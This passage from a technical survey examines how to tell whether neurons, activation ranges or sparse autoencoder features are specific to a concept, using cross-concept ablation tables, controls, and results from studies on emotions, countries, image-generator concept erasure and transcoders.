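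$$z_c=\frac{s_c-\mu}{\sigma}\ge 0.5 .$$

This last condition is weak. A unit that scores equally for 12 of the countries and zero for the other four has a $z_c$ of about 0.58 for each of the 12, so it could count as specific to all of them. A unit that scores equally for two countries and zero for the other 14 passes even more easily, with a $z_c$ of about 2.6 for both. The top unit for Iran also had high scores on questions about Azerbaijan. When Yamamoto and colleagues switched off the Mexican units, questions about Mexico were affected most, and Spain was the second most affected country on average over six models. Requiring a margin over the nearest competitor would reject units that score equally for two countries, but it would also reject units that a model needs for questions about Mexico because of what Mexico has in common with Spain.

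### When the target needs its shared neurons

If only the four neurons in the worked example contribute to A, n3 accounts for 5 of the 21 points. Dropping n1 and n3 leaves only n2 on A's list, with 29% of the total. If A is Ireland's capital and B is Ireland's currency, n3 may represent Ireland, and the model would then need it to answer the question about the capital properly. A list without n3 is more specific but no longer a full account of how the model produces the answer.

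The drop in effect from removing QRNCA's common neurons could be harmless if those neurons only helped to choose a letter. Evidence from reward models, which score another model's answers during training, is harder to dismiss. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) divides neurons into those for helpfulness only, those for harmlessness only, and those for both. Switching off the shared group lowered accuracy by 10.0 percentage points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 on helpfulness tasks. Switching off the harmlessness-only neurons lowered harmlessness accuracy by 1.2 points, and switching off the helpfulness-only neurons lowered helpfulness accuracy by 0.8. Set difference would therefore discard the group with the largest effect on both kinds of task. These figures are averages over several models, and the effects also depend on how many neurons each group contains.

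By contrast, *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs* (2026) reports that the neurons left after removing common ones mainly affected their own tasks. Researchers have to measure whether enough of the effect survives the removal for each concept. A short list such as n2 alone may be best for a monitor, because n3 would raise false alarms about B. Someone who wants to erase A would have to either switch off n3 as well and accept some damage to B, or leave n3 on and risk that the model can still produce A.

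## What else changes when the neurons are switched off

If neurons score high for one concept and low for others, switching them off should harm the model's performance on that concept and little else. Researchers test this by switching the neurons off and measuring the effect on both the target concept and the competing ones. The specificity they measure depends on the intervention, so it can change if they replace the neurons' activations with a different value, switch off more neurons or test other concepts.

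### The cross-concept ablation table

Suppose a researcher has a set of neurons for each concept. They switch off one set at a time and test the model on every concept. The results fill a table with a row for each set and a column for each tested concept. Let $D_{AB}$ be the drop in accuracy on concept B when the neurons for concept A are off. Diagonal entries such as $D_{AA}$ are effects on the target, and all other entries are off-target effects. For example:

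| | Drop on A | Drop on B |
|---|---|---|
| A's neurons off | 40 | 30 |
| B's neurons off | 5 | 10 |

Three measures summarise such a table:

$$\text{difference}_A = D_{AA}-D_{AB},\qquad \text{ratio}_A=\frac{D_{AA}}{D_{AB}},\qquad \text{interaction}=D_{AA}+D_{BB}-D_{AB}-D_{BA}.$$

A's neurons look more specific when measured by the difference (10, against 5 for B's), but B's look more specific when measured by the ratio (2, against 1.33 for A's). The interaction is the sum of the two differences, 15, and describes both sets together.

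Suppose that no neuron is specific to anything. Each ablation has a strength $s$, each concept has a fragility $f$, and the damage is their sum, so that $D_{AB}=s_A+f_B$. The difference for A's neurons is then $f_A-f_B$. The strength cancels, but A's neurons will still look specific if A is the more fragile concept. The difference for B's neurons is $f_B-f_A$, so the interaction is zero. If strength and fragility add, then, they can't produce an interaction of 15 on their own. If they multiply instead, so that $D_{AB}=s_A f_B$, the two ratios are $f_A/f_B$ and $f_B/f_A$, and their product is 1. The product in the example is 2.67, so the table contains some evidence of specificity whether the two add or multiply.

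The difference is well suited to deciding whether to apply a particular ablation, because it is in the same units as the harm users would notice. But it depends on the ablation's strength, so halving the damage to both concepts also halves the difference. The ratio would stay the same, which makes it better for comparing sets of neurons of different sizes, but it becomes unreliable when the off-target effect is close to zero, as happened with the probability change ratio. The interaction shows whether two concepts rely on different neurons at all, and it is the best choice when one concept may be more fragile than the other, as with Chinese and English in the audit of 17 language models.

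A positive interaction does not mean that both sets are specific. If switching off B's neurons had no effect, and switching off A's lowered concept A by 40 points and concept B by 25, the interaction would also be 15. Even in the example, concept B loses 30 points when A's neurons are off and only 10 when its own are off, so someone who looked only at B's column would conclude that A's neurons matter more for B. With more than two concepts, researchers usually average the off-target effects in a row, but they should also report the largest, which an average can hide.

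### The floor at chance accuracy

Accuracy on a balanced test rarely falls much below the level of guessing, and this floor distorts all three measures. Suppose the questions in the example have four options, so guessing gives 25%, and the model starts at 90% on A and 55% on B. It can then lose 65 points on A but only 30 on B. Dividing each drop by the largest possible drop gives a very different table:

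| | Share of possible drop on A | Share of possible drop on B |
|---|---|---|
| A's neurons off | 62% | 100% |
| B's neurons off | 8% | 33% |

Switching off A's neurons reduces the model to guessing on B, while on A it keeps more than a third of its advantage over guessing. The difference for A's neurons is now −38, the ratio is 0.62 and the interaction is −13. This didn't show in the original table because B had so little accuracy to lose. The damage to B could be greater than these figures indicate, since accuracy doesn't reflect any further damage once the model is guessing.

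The floor can also make a set look less specific than it is. Once accuracy on the target falls to chance, a larger ablation can only add off-target damage. Researchers can reduce both problems by choosing concepts that the model initially handles with about equal accuracy, and by keeping the ablation small enough that accuracy on every concept stays above chance. They can also measure loss, which keeps rising as the correct answer becomes less probable.

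### Controls

Each of the usual controls excludes a different explanation for a large drop on the target:

| Control | Explanation it excludes |
|---|---|
| Random sets of the same size in the same layers | Switching off any neurons there would do as much damage |
| Prompts that played no part in the search | The neurons matter only for peculiarities of the search prompts |
| Both zero and mean ablation | The damage comes from an unnatural activation value |
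| Several ablation sizes | The result holds only at one convenient size |
| Tests of general ability | The model has lost something that every task needs, such as following the answer format |

Random sets of neurons are a weak baseline because most neurons contribute little to any given answer. The other rows of the ablation table are a stronger baseline because they contain neurons that matter for a similar concept. Matching the layers is important because switching off the same number of neurons can do more damage in one layer than in another.

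The choice between zero and mean ablation matters because accuracy can drop when the model loses the information a neuron carried, and the replacement value may also disturb later layers. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, 2024) compared replacement values on random units in the attention layers of four models. Before ablation, Mistral 7B predicted the next token correctly 60% of the time. With half the units ablated, accuracy was 51% when each unit was set to its most common value, 50% with its mean and 48% with zero. Accuracy fell to between 18% and 27% when the units took activations from random characters, random tokens or generated text. All these methods remove the same information, so most of the additional drop in accuracy came from the new values.

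Zero and mean ablation gave similar results, which is unsurprising because most of these attention units have activations centred on zero. The choice between them could matter more for MLP neurons, whose activations need not be centred on zero.

### A table for 46 tasks

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* uses gradients to find the neurons that matter most for a task, then measures how ablating them affects other tasks. It covers 46 tasks from four domains and six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. The researchers wrote pairs of similar problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, and ranked MLP neurons by attribution patching. They replaced the activations of a task's top 0.1% of neurons with those from the alternative version of each problem, and tested the model on each of the other 45 tasks.

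Accuracy fell by 25.9% on average for tasks in the same domain and by 2.5% for tasks in other domains. The pattern was similar with zero ablation, mean ablation and other set sizes. The models' original accuracy ranged only from 81% to 85% across the domains, so differences in how far accuracy could fall are unlikely to explain the result.

| Domain of the ablated neurons | Drop in the same domain | Drop in other domains | Difference | Ratio |
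|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% | 29.0 | 10.6 |
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% | about 20 | 44.3 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% | 11.9 | 3.9 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% | 5.9 | 4.0 |

Formal reasoning has the largest difference, but language has by far the largest ratio. The off-target drop for language is so small that raising it to 1% would cut the ratio by more than half. The overall figure of 25.9% mostly reflects formal reasoning, which has 20 of the tasks and therefore 380 of the 580 pairs within a domain. Weighting the four domains equally gives an average of 19.1%.

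When the language neurons were switched off, the models' written reasoning was largely intact but contained grammatical errors. Switching off the physical-reasoning neurons instead led the models to wrong conclusions, written in well-formed sentences. These distinct errors are good evidence against a general breakdown.

However, the same results are evidence against specificity at a finer level. The comparison leaves out each set's effect on its own task, so the 32.0% is the damage to other formal-reasoning tasks when the neurons for one are switched off. Neurons found with addition problems may be specific to formal reasoning, but probably not to addition.

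### Emotions in speech

Emotions are closer competitors than grammar and physics. Zhao, Schuller and Sisman (2026), in *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*, studied three models that listen to a recording and choose the speaker's emotion from a numbered list. They ranked neurons by how often they fire for each emotion, without gradients, and set the top 0.5% to zero. They compared four ranking rules on recordings that they had not used for the search. These are the average changes in accuracy, in percentage points, over three collections of recordings:

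| Ranking rule | Qwen2.5-Omni: own emotion / others | Kimi-Audio: own / others | Audio Flamingo 3: own / others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firing frequency | −7.6 / −7.3 | +0.3 / −0.6 | −34.6 / −35.3 |
| Entropy (LAPE) | +1.0 / 0.0 | −0.8 / −0.9 | −6.5 / −1.9 |
| Distance from average frequency | −13.1 / +0.2 | −13.6 / −1.3 | −15.2 / −2.0 |
| Margin over runner-up (ConAct) | −13.5 / +1.8 | −11.7 / +0.4 | −14.6 / +0.7 |
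| Random neurons | +0.3 | −0.5 | −0.1 |

Selecting neurons by firing frequency alone picked out ones that Audio Flamingo 3 needed for every emotion. Switching them off cut its average accuracy by 35 points, from about 54% to about 19%, roughly what guessing among five emotions would give. A researcher who tested only the target emotion would have seen a drop of 34.6 points and might have reported an exceptionally strong set of emotion neurons. The control with randomly chosen neurons would not have revealed the mistake, because switching those off had almost no effect.

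The distance and margin rules gave much better results, with large drops in accuracy on the target emotion and small changes on the others. With the margin rule, accuracy on the other emotions even rose slightly. Ablating the anger neurons, for example, may have made the model less likely to answer "anger", so that it missed more angry recordings but mislabelled fewer sad ones as angry. Amplifying the same neurons raised accuracy on the target by about 2 to 3 points and slightly lowered it on the others, which also fits this explanation.

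Zhao and colleagues shuffled the option numbers for each recording, so a preference for a certain number can't explain the results, but a preference for a certain emotion word could. Counting how often the model wrongly answers "anger" would help to separate a preference for the word from recognition of the emotion. If switching off the neurons reduces these wrong answers as much as the correct ones, the neurons affect the choice of label more than the recognition of anger.

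Switching off more neurons did more damage to the recognition of both the target emotion and the others. The choice of 0.5% was a compromise between a strong effect on the target and a small effect on the rest. Switching off neurons found with one collection of recordings often still affected mainly the same emotion in tests on another collection. The neurons for neutral speech transferred least well, perhaps because models recognise neutral speech by the absence of other emotions.

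### When other concepts suffer

An ablation can fail in two ways that the difference does not separate. A set of neurons is exclusive if switching it off leaves other concepts intact. It is sufficient if switching it off is enough to remove the target. A difference of 5 could come from drops of 65 and 60, in which case the set is far from exclusive, or from drops of 5 and 0, in which case the target has survived. (Some papers describe this second property as necessity, because the model needs the neurons for the concept.)

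Exclusivity was the problem for the neurons that fire most often in Audio Flamingo 3, and it is also a problem in *From Heads to Neurons*, whose 15 groups allow a direct comparison of shared and task-specific neurons. The study uses two models and four tasks: answering questions about pictures, reading text in them, writing captions, and matching pictures to captions. All four use the same 12,000 images, so differences between tasks do not come from different pictures. The researchers used 7,000 of the images to search for neurons and kept 3,000 for testing.

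The researchers measured how far each neuron's contribution to the hidden state points towards the correct answer. They then disrupted the attention heads that matter most for the task and ranked the neurons, without using gradients, by how much of this contribution disappeared.

Masking the top 1% of neurons for a task reduced performance by an average of 18.4% of its original value in LLaVA-1.5-7B and 21.9% in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, compared with 1.2% and 2.0% for random neurons. For questions about pictures, the drops were 27.3% and 36.5%. Masking the neurons found by QRNCA, which uses gradients, reduced performance on these questions by 20.8% and 24.5%. Masking the neurons found by ranking the entropy of firing frequencies sometimes improved performance.

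The researchers then masked each group separately. Groups shared by several tasks generally did more damage than the group unique to the task, especially if one of those tasks was answering questions. For captioning, the most damaging group was the one shared with text reading, but when the researchers removed the text from the images, it was the one shared with question answering. Much of a model's captioning ability therefore seems to depend on neurons that it also uses for other tasks, as with the shared neurons in reward models. The size of the gap is less certain, because the main comparison is between a single task-specific group and the most damaging of several shared groups, which makes the shared neurons look more important.

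Mansi, Kori and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning*, studied the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5. They use "neuron" to mean a weight in the cross-attention layers, where the developing picture draws on the words of the prompt, rather than a unit in an MLP. They ranked these weights by the gradient of the CLIP score, which measures how well a picture matches its prompt, and kept those whose gradient was more than two standard deviations above the average.

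This procedure found 23 neurons for the style of Van Gogh. Switching them off was enough to remove the style, but it also spoiled pictures for unrelated prompts, such as one for a realistic man, so the neurons did not serve that style alone. The evidence is a set of sample pictures, which show that this damage occurs but not how often.

Even a gentler method affected more than the style. Mansi and colleagues instead fine-tuned the model to forget Van Gogh. On prompts that asked for his style, their score for the style fell from 0.88 to 0.18, and their score for the other things mentioned in the prompts fell from 0.93 to 0.82. The second drop was concentrated in roses, flowers, trees and similar subjects, which the researchers attribute to how often Van Gogh painted them. A test with only portraits or cars might have missed this damage.

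*Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the sets of components that respond to each of 40 concepts in an image generator. It found Jaccard similarities of up to 0.71, even for some pairs of concepts from different categories. If two sets are the same size, a similarity of 0.71 means that they share about 83% of their members. Random sets would overlap that much only if each contained about 83% of all components.

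One reason for the overlap may be how Li and colleagues select components. They compare the response to a prompt about the concept with the response to an empty prompt, so a component that responds to any text would be selected for every concept. Each of their "Unit Neurons" is also an entire linear module containing many weights, so two concepts could use different parts of the same module. The overlap suggests that switching off a whole module would harm other concepts, but it does not show by how much.

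Harada and Hamada found the opposite for personality traits. The top 10% of neurons for each pair of traits overlapped far less than random sets would. But their ranking compares one trait with all the rest, so a neuron that ranks high because it fires for extraversion will tend to rank low for agreeableness, which partly explains the low overlap. Despite the low overlap, interventions for one trait often produced another.

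### When the concept survives

The same experiment with Stable Diffusion found 14 neurons for "dog", but the model still drew dogs after the researchers switched off all 14. Mansi and colleagues conclude that information about dogs is spread across the network. The ranking may also have missed important weights, because it uses the plain gradient instead of a contribution score. A concrete object may also be harder to remove this way than a style.

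Fine-tuning the model and searching for the relevant neurons again after every step removed dogs. When the loss had no term to protect other concepts, this more thorough removal also damaged pictures of cats, the concept nearest to dogs, but not pictures of mountains or rocks.

Text models provide similar examples. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Have “Emotion Neurons”?*, used about 294,000 artificial dialogues, each written to express one of six emotions. They selected 1% of the neurons by entropy, as LAPE does, masked the neurons for one emotion at a time, and asked the model to name the emotion in dialogues from a separate 5% of the data.

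In Llama 3.1 8B, masking the disgust neurons reduced accuracy on disgust from 96.1% to 37.2%. Masking the happiness neurons hardly changed accuracy on happiness, and masking the anger neurons slightly raised accuracy on anger. In the 70-billion-parameter version, masking the disgust neurons had little effect on accuracy on disgust, while masking the surprise neurons reduced accuracy on surprise from 93.2% to 73.8%. The size of the neuron sets does not explain these differences, since anger had the largest set in the smaller model and surprise had the smallest in the larger one.

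Overlap does not explain them either. The anger and disgust neurons in the smaller model overlapped by 48%, yet masking the anger neurons had the opposite effect on anger to the one that masking the disgust neurons had on disgust. Emotions often shared neurons. The six lists contain 9,069 entries, but 1% of the model's neurons is only about 4,600, so the average emotion neuron is on about two lists. Lee and colleagues suggest that other neurons compensate when those for happiness or anger are off. This is plausible, but the same result would occur if the ranking had picked neurons that fire for anger without contributing to the answer.

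Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Emotion and Rhetoric Neurons in LLM?*, had even less success with ordinary ablation. They also ranked neurons in Llama 3.1 8B by entropy, but used everyday conversations and added four rhetorical devices. Setting the neurons to zero raised accuracy for five of the six emotions, including disgust, and for three of the four devices. Their second method, mean substitution, raised it for four emotions and the same three devices. It replaces each neuron's value with the average of the other neurons in the layer rather than the neuron's own average, so it does not keep each neuron within its normal range.

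| Change in accuracy | Happiness | Sadness | Anger | Fear | Surprise | Disgust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | +5.5 | +4.3 | +7.9 | +1.2 | −2.9 | +3.5 |
| Mean of other neurons | +6.8 | −1.1 | +5.8 | +5.4 | −3.6 | +5.6 |
| Adaptive masking | −9.3 | −8.6 | −10.1 | −7.9 | −11.4 | −14.3 |

For disgust, one study found a drop of 59 points and another study of the same model found a rise of 3.5. The dialogues may explain some of the difference. The ranking formulas, as printed, also differ. Lee and colleagues first convert each neuron's firing frequencies into shares that add up to 1. Zheng and colleagues' formula omits this step, so a neuron that almost never fires for any emotion would have a very low entropy and count as highly selective.

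Adaptive masking, the proposed remedy, lowered accuracy for every emotion. But it tests a different set of neurons, the 10% whose average activation differs most between target and other sentences, and weakens them instead of switching them off. If accuracy on a development set does not fall, it changes the selection and weakens the neurons more. The later drops on separate test data show that the effect generalises, but a procedure that adjusts an ablation until accuracy falls will tend to produce a drop. Applying the same adjustment to a random 10% of neurons would show how much of the drop depends on the selection. The accuracy changes also cover only the target emotion, so they provide no evidence about whether the neurons are exclusive to it.

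When a concept survives ablation, a natural next step is to ablate more neurons, as Lee and colleagues did in the larger Llama model. Increasing the masked share from 1% to 5% raised the loss on anger from about 2 points to 4 or 5. The loss on surprise was already above 20 points at 1% and grew only to about 22. The gradual growth for anger could be due to backup neurons further down the ranking or to the general damage that larger ablations do. Only the results for the other emotions can distinguish these explanations. In the speech models, those results worsened as more neurons were ablated. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* proposes range masking, which tries to limit this damage by switching a neuron off only when its activation is in the range typical of the target concept.

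## Whether units other than whole neurons are more specific

There is good evidence that neurons are polysemantic, but it doesn't follow that the whole neuron is the wrong unit. Range masking rests on that inference, which also motivates much recent work. A neuron can be an imperfect unit and still be as specific as anything else available, so the alternatives have to pass the same tests of off-target effects. The main alternatives are part of a neuron's activation range, features learned by an auxiliary network, and groups of neurons.

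### Activation ranges

*Neurons Speak in Ranges* calls its method NeuronLens. For each unit, NeuronLens computes the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the activation on training texts about the target concept. The concept's range is

$$[\mu-2.5\sigma,\ \mu+2.5\sigma].$$

To erase the concept, NeuronLens sets the unit to zero whenever its activation falls inside this range. The units are coordinates of the hidden state near the end of the model, not MLP neurons, and the researchers ranked them by activation, not gradient. Concepts often share units under this ranking. The overlap of more than 60% between positive and negative film reviews was measured on the top 30% of units for each, and is at least twice the level expected by chance.

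The researchers found that a unit's activations for one concept usually follow a roughly normal distribution, and that different concepts often have different means. But the range is wide, so the means must be far apart before it spares much. If two concepts have normal distributions with equal spread, the share of the competing concept's activations inside the target's range is:

| Distance between the means, in standard deviations | Competing activations inside the range |
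|---|---|
| 0 | 99% |
| 1 | 93% |
| 2 | 69% |
| 3 | 31% |
| 4 | 7% |

At a distance of 2, the AUROC is 0.92. Most researchers would call that good separation, but range masking would still zero the unit on more than two thirds of the competing texts.

The main experiments compare range masking with full masking, which zeroes the same units on every text. They use news articles on four topics (AG-News), messages expressing six emotions, and encyclopedia entries in 14 categories (DBpedia). These are the changes in accuracy, in percentage points:

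| Model and dataset | Full masking: target / competing | Range masking: target / competing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, AG-News | −87.1 / −15.5 | −84.9 / −6.3 |
| GPT-2, emotions | −73.5 / −10.3 | −73.7 / −4.4 |
| GPT-2, DBpedia | −81.0 / −15.4 | −78.2 / −1.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, AG-News | −93.4 / −66.0 | −93.5 / −48.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, emotions | −79.5 / −69.6 | −79.7 / −59.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, DBpedia | −99.2 / −91.2 | −98.6 / −66.3 |

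The GPT-2 results look impressive except on AG-News, where the model's confidence on competing topics fell more under range masking (22.3 points) than under full masking (16.3). The researchers had also fine-tuned GPT-2 to classify these texts. This pushes the last layers to separate the concepts being tested, so ranges specific to one concept are easier to find there than in a general-purpose model.

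Llama had no such training, and its results are much weaker. On AG-News, it started at 100% on the competing topics, where guessing would give 25%. Full masking removed 88% of its advantage over guessing, and range masking removed 65%. Range masking therefore does less damage than full masking, but it still does too much for a range to belong to one concept.

Even the weaker claim needs a qualification. Both methods cut Llama's accuracy on the target topic to about 7%, well below guessing, and equal drops to such a low level don't show that the methods were equally strong. Fully masking fewer units might have erased the target with less damage elsewhere. In GPT-2, range masking's advantage grew with the share of units masked, and full masking caused a steep collapse only when more than about half were masked.

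The later paper *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with NeuronLens, found almost no gain in specificity from range masking on a different model, Gemma 2 2B. It measured specificity by subtracting the average drop on competing concepts from the drop on the target. On AG-News, the difference was 8.1 points for range masking and 9.6 for full masking. On three of the other four datasets, the two methods were within 0.2 points of each other.

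Range masking's benefit for general ability is more consistent. Full masking for AG-News raised Llama's perplexity on Wikipedia text from 7.0 to 12.8, while range masking raised it only to 8.0. Gemma's perplexity rose by 16.9 with full masking and by 1.0 with range masking. Range masking probably does less damage because much ordinary text produces activations outside the ranges measured on the labelled examples.

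### Signals in the extreme tail

NeuronLens treats activations near the mean as the most typical of a concept. For one Llama unit associated with science and technology, texts with activations near the mean were about microprocessors, while those with activations near the top of the range mixed technology with business, such as subscription plans for wireless internet.

*SuperActivators* (Goldberg, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite pattern with concept vectors, which are directions in the hidden state that researchers associate with a concept. A token's score is the dot product of its hidden state with this vector. For a concept such as joy, many tokens inside a joyful passage scored no higher than tokens from texts without joy. Only the highest scores were clearly separate from the rest, but most texts or images with the concept contained at least one token that scored this high.

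Their detector therefore reports a concept if any token's score exceeds a threshold set by the top few percent of scores on tokens labelled with the concept. They measured performance by F1, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases found. On COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, the detector scored 0.83, compared with 0.69 for asking the model directly. On a sarcasm dataset, it scored 0.87, compared with 0.74 for the best alternative. Some of the gain may come just from using each text's highest score, since the main comparison leaves out the ordinary version of that method.

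The best threshold usually fell within the top 2–10% of scores, so the extreme tail is a good default. But for one sarcasm dataset the best threshold included the top 40%, and concepts from sparse autoencoders also did best with a larger share.

The difference between the two studies makes sense given their units. Researchers choose a concept vector so that a higher score means more of the concept, whereas a hidden-state coordinate has no such preferred direction. MLP neurons are like concept vectors here, because their activation rises as the hidden state matches their input vector. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found that the texts that activated an MLP neuron most strongly were about as coherent as those for learned features, but that neurons did noticeably worse than learned features when texts were sampled from the whole range of activations.

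This is a problem for applying NeuronLens unchanged to MLP neurons. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 10 on 1% of the tokens in texts about Dublin and 0 on the rest. Its mean is 0.1 and its standard deviation is about 1, so range masking would only affect activations between −2.4 and 2.6 and would leave all the activations of 10 in place.

A monitor can use only the tail of strongest activations, because one token in the tail is enough to raise an alarm. Erasing a concept is harder, because the weaker activations may also contribute to the output, and suppressing them brings back the overlap with other concepts. Goldberg and colleagues tested detection and localisation, so their results do not show how much of a concept's effect on the output comes from the tail.

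### Sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns new units instead of dividing existing ones. Given a vector $x$ of activations, it computes a longer list of features $f$ and uses them to rebuild $x$:

$$f=g(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b)+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}\,f+b .$$

Here $g$ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU. Training favors accurate copies with few active features, in the hope that each feature will represent one concept. To switch off feature $i$, a researcher sets $f_i$ to zero and puts the resulting copy back into the model.

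Fereidouni and colleagues measured how far apart a unit's activations are for different concepts. Their score compares the entropy $H$ of the pooled activations with the average entropy for each of $k$ concepts:

$$D=\sqrt{\frac{H(\text{all concepts pooled})-\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}H(\text{concept } i)}{\log_2 k}} .$$

The score is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. On AG-News, it averaged 0.37 for Gemma's hidden-state coordinates, 0.65 for an SAE with about 16,000 features and 0.71 for one with about 65,000. On emotions, the gain was smaller, from 0.32 to 0.45 with the larger SAE.

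The scoring may exaggerate this advantage, because a unit that is active for only one concept automatically scores 1. A feature that fired on a single sentence in the dataset would therefore count as perfectly separable, and wide SAEs are likely to have many such rarely active features.

The erasure experiments are a better test of specificity. Besides masking, Fereidouni and colleagues tried a method that weakens each activation according to how typical it is of the target. If $\pi(x)$ is the estimated probability that activation $x$ came from a text about the target, the method replaces $x$ with $(1-\pi(x))\,x$. It does this only within 2.5 standard deviations of the target's mean. An activation three times as likely under the target as under all competitors together keeps a quarter of its value. The table shows the drop on the target minus the average drop on competing concepts, in percentage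 points of accuracy, for one of the larger SAEs:

| Dataset | Weakening: coordinates / SAE features | Full masking: coordinates / SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 22.4 / 30.2 | 11.5 / 0.0 |
| AG-News | 34.7 / 60.1 | 9.6 / 60.2 |
| Emotions | 5.1 / 23.1 | 3.8 / 12.0 |
| DBpedia | 11.3 / 39.9 | 16.9 / 27.5 |
| Types of name | 7.9 / 50.7 | 13.4 / 38.2 |

Weakening was more selective with features in 38 of 40 comparisons across four SAEs and two measures (accuracy and confidence), but full masking was more selective with features in only 19 of 40. On AG-News, full masking had a large selective effect on accuracy, but confidence fell almost equally for target and competing topics. The benefit of features thus depends on acting on only part of their activity. The best methods also use labelled texts for every competing concept, so they protect only concepts the researcher has listed.

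These results are weak evidence against MLP neurons, however, because the comparison was with hidden-state coordinates, which are not a privileged basis.

In *The Knowledge Microscope*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) compared features with MLP neurons. The same team had earlier found that different phrasings of a fact rely on different neurons. They used Gemma 2 models, the ParaRel facts and a published method for locating knowledge neurons. Switching off features of the hidden state after the MLP lowered the probability of the right answer by about 85%, nearly twice the effect of switching off neurons. Switching off features of the MLP activations had almost as large an effect. A language model could also predict much more accurately when a feature would fire than when a neuron would.

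The drop in probability may overstate the features' effect, because the method replaces the original activations with an imperfect copy, and the drop includes any damage from the copying. Running the model with the copy and every feature left on would measure this damage.

In a separate test of activation, Chen and colleagues fed the model mixtures of facts. The features' average activation rose with the share of facts from their own relations, while the neurons were active even when that share was zero. But the test favours the features, because the researchers had chosen them for being highly active on those facts, whereas they had chosen the neurons by attribution, which does not require selective activation.

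Their last experiment comes closest to testing specificity. They taught the models 1,500 invented private facts, such as a made-up person's social security number, and then tried to erase them by setting MLP weights to zero:

| Approximate score after erasure | Edit based on features | Edit based on neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Private fact no longer recalled | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Not recalled when rephrased | 0.70 | 0.25 |
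| Unrelated questions still answered correctly | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Relative change in perplexity | 0.10 | 0.30 |

The neuron edit did worse on both the target and everything else, so a difference in strength alone doesn't explain the result. But it removed each neuron's entire output vector, while the feature edit removed only selected weights, so a finer edit might have improved the neuron results too. The published rule for choosing those weights is also unclear, because it uses a feature's number as a row number in the weight matrix, even though the two numbers refer to different things. The unrelated questions are far competitors, so they don't show whether erasing one private fact spares others about the same person.

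### The costs of learned features

An SAE never reconstructs a model's activations completely, so researchers who trace a computation through its features have to add an error term for the missing part. This term may influence the model's answer but has no interpretation. Arora and colleagues cite this problem, along with feature splitting and absorption, as a reason for preferring neurons.

Splitting occurs when one broad feature in a small SAE becomes several narrower ones in a larger SAE. A feature for capital cities, for example, might become separate features for European capitals and American state capitals. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) explains that the new features tend not to overlap, because overlap would activate several at once and exceed the limit on active features. A feature's specificity therefore depends partly on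 the size of SAE the researcher chose.

Absorption leaves gaps in what a broad feature covers. If a narrower feature already covers Dublin, also activating the feature for capitals would increase the training loss, so the capitals feature may not activate on Dublin. A monitor that reads the capitals feature would then miss Dublin, and switching the feature off would leave the model's processing of Dublin largely unchanged.

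Learned features can be shared, too. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) found that some features recur across distinct tasks in which a model learns from examples in its prompt. The selected features matter to these tasks, since switching them off lowered accuracy in all 12 combinations of task and sparse autoencoder design. The controls were features with similar activity.

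Results can also differ sharply between models. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) studied two models of gene activity in single cells. It measured how much switching off a feature disrupted the genes that matched the feature's label, relative to all other genes. The median ratio was 2.36 in Geneformer. In scGPT, it was 0.98, and none of the 50 features tested reached 2, so a feature can have a plausible label without having a specific effect.

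Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) use a stricter test in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods. They test whether a unit carries a single variable in a computation, such as a carried digit in an addition. They replace the unit's value with its value from a run on another prompt, then check whether the answer changes as it would if only that variable had changed. SAE features did no better than hidden-state coordinates. The best method in the benchmark, distributed alignment search, uses labelled examples to learn which directions carry the variable. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), methods with nonlinear functions later improved results on this test substantially. Learning new units can therefore help, but the gain seems to come more from training on the variable of interest than from sparsity.

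### Features that are neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski examined transcoders, which resemble SAEs but reproduce an MLP's output from its input instead of reconstructing its activations. They compared each feature's input and output vectors with those of every neuron in the layer. They called a feature a neuron feature if both its vectors had a cosine similarity above about 0.6 or 0.7 with those of the same neuron.

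Across 13 transcoders, such features were common in late layers and rare in early ones. In Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, they made up 6–37% of the features in late layers but 58–83% of all feature activations. They were also far more stable across training runs. For a transcoder with about 32,000 features, around 94% of the neuron features had a close match in a second run, compared with about 9% of the others.

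A neuron feature typically fired about a third as often as its neuron, on a subset of the same texts. So it is roughly the neuron with a threshold applied, which fits the finding that neurons are most coherent at their highest activations. Some of the apparent advantage of learned features may come from ignoring weak activations, which researchers can do without training anything.

Shabalin and Piotrowski tested this idea by keeping only the most active neurons in each layer and fitting a linear correction to the output. This model matched the original's predictions better than one built from transcoders, even though it reproduced the MLP's output less accurately. Some of what transcoders reproduce therefore seems to matter little to the model's behaviour.

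Neurons did clearly worse than transcoder features on narrow concepts. For 1,500 two-word phrases, the best neurons had an average AUROC of 0.988, but AUROC is misleading here because the phrases are rare. The text that most activated the chosen neuron contained the phrase in close to 0% of cases, compared with 75.6% for transcoder features. In Gemma 4 26B, a mixture-of-experts model with many more neurons, the figure for neurons was 20.1%. The stable features are mostly neurons, but the less stable ones include concepts that no single neuron represents.

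### Circuits made of neurons

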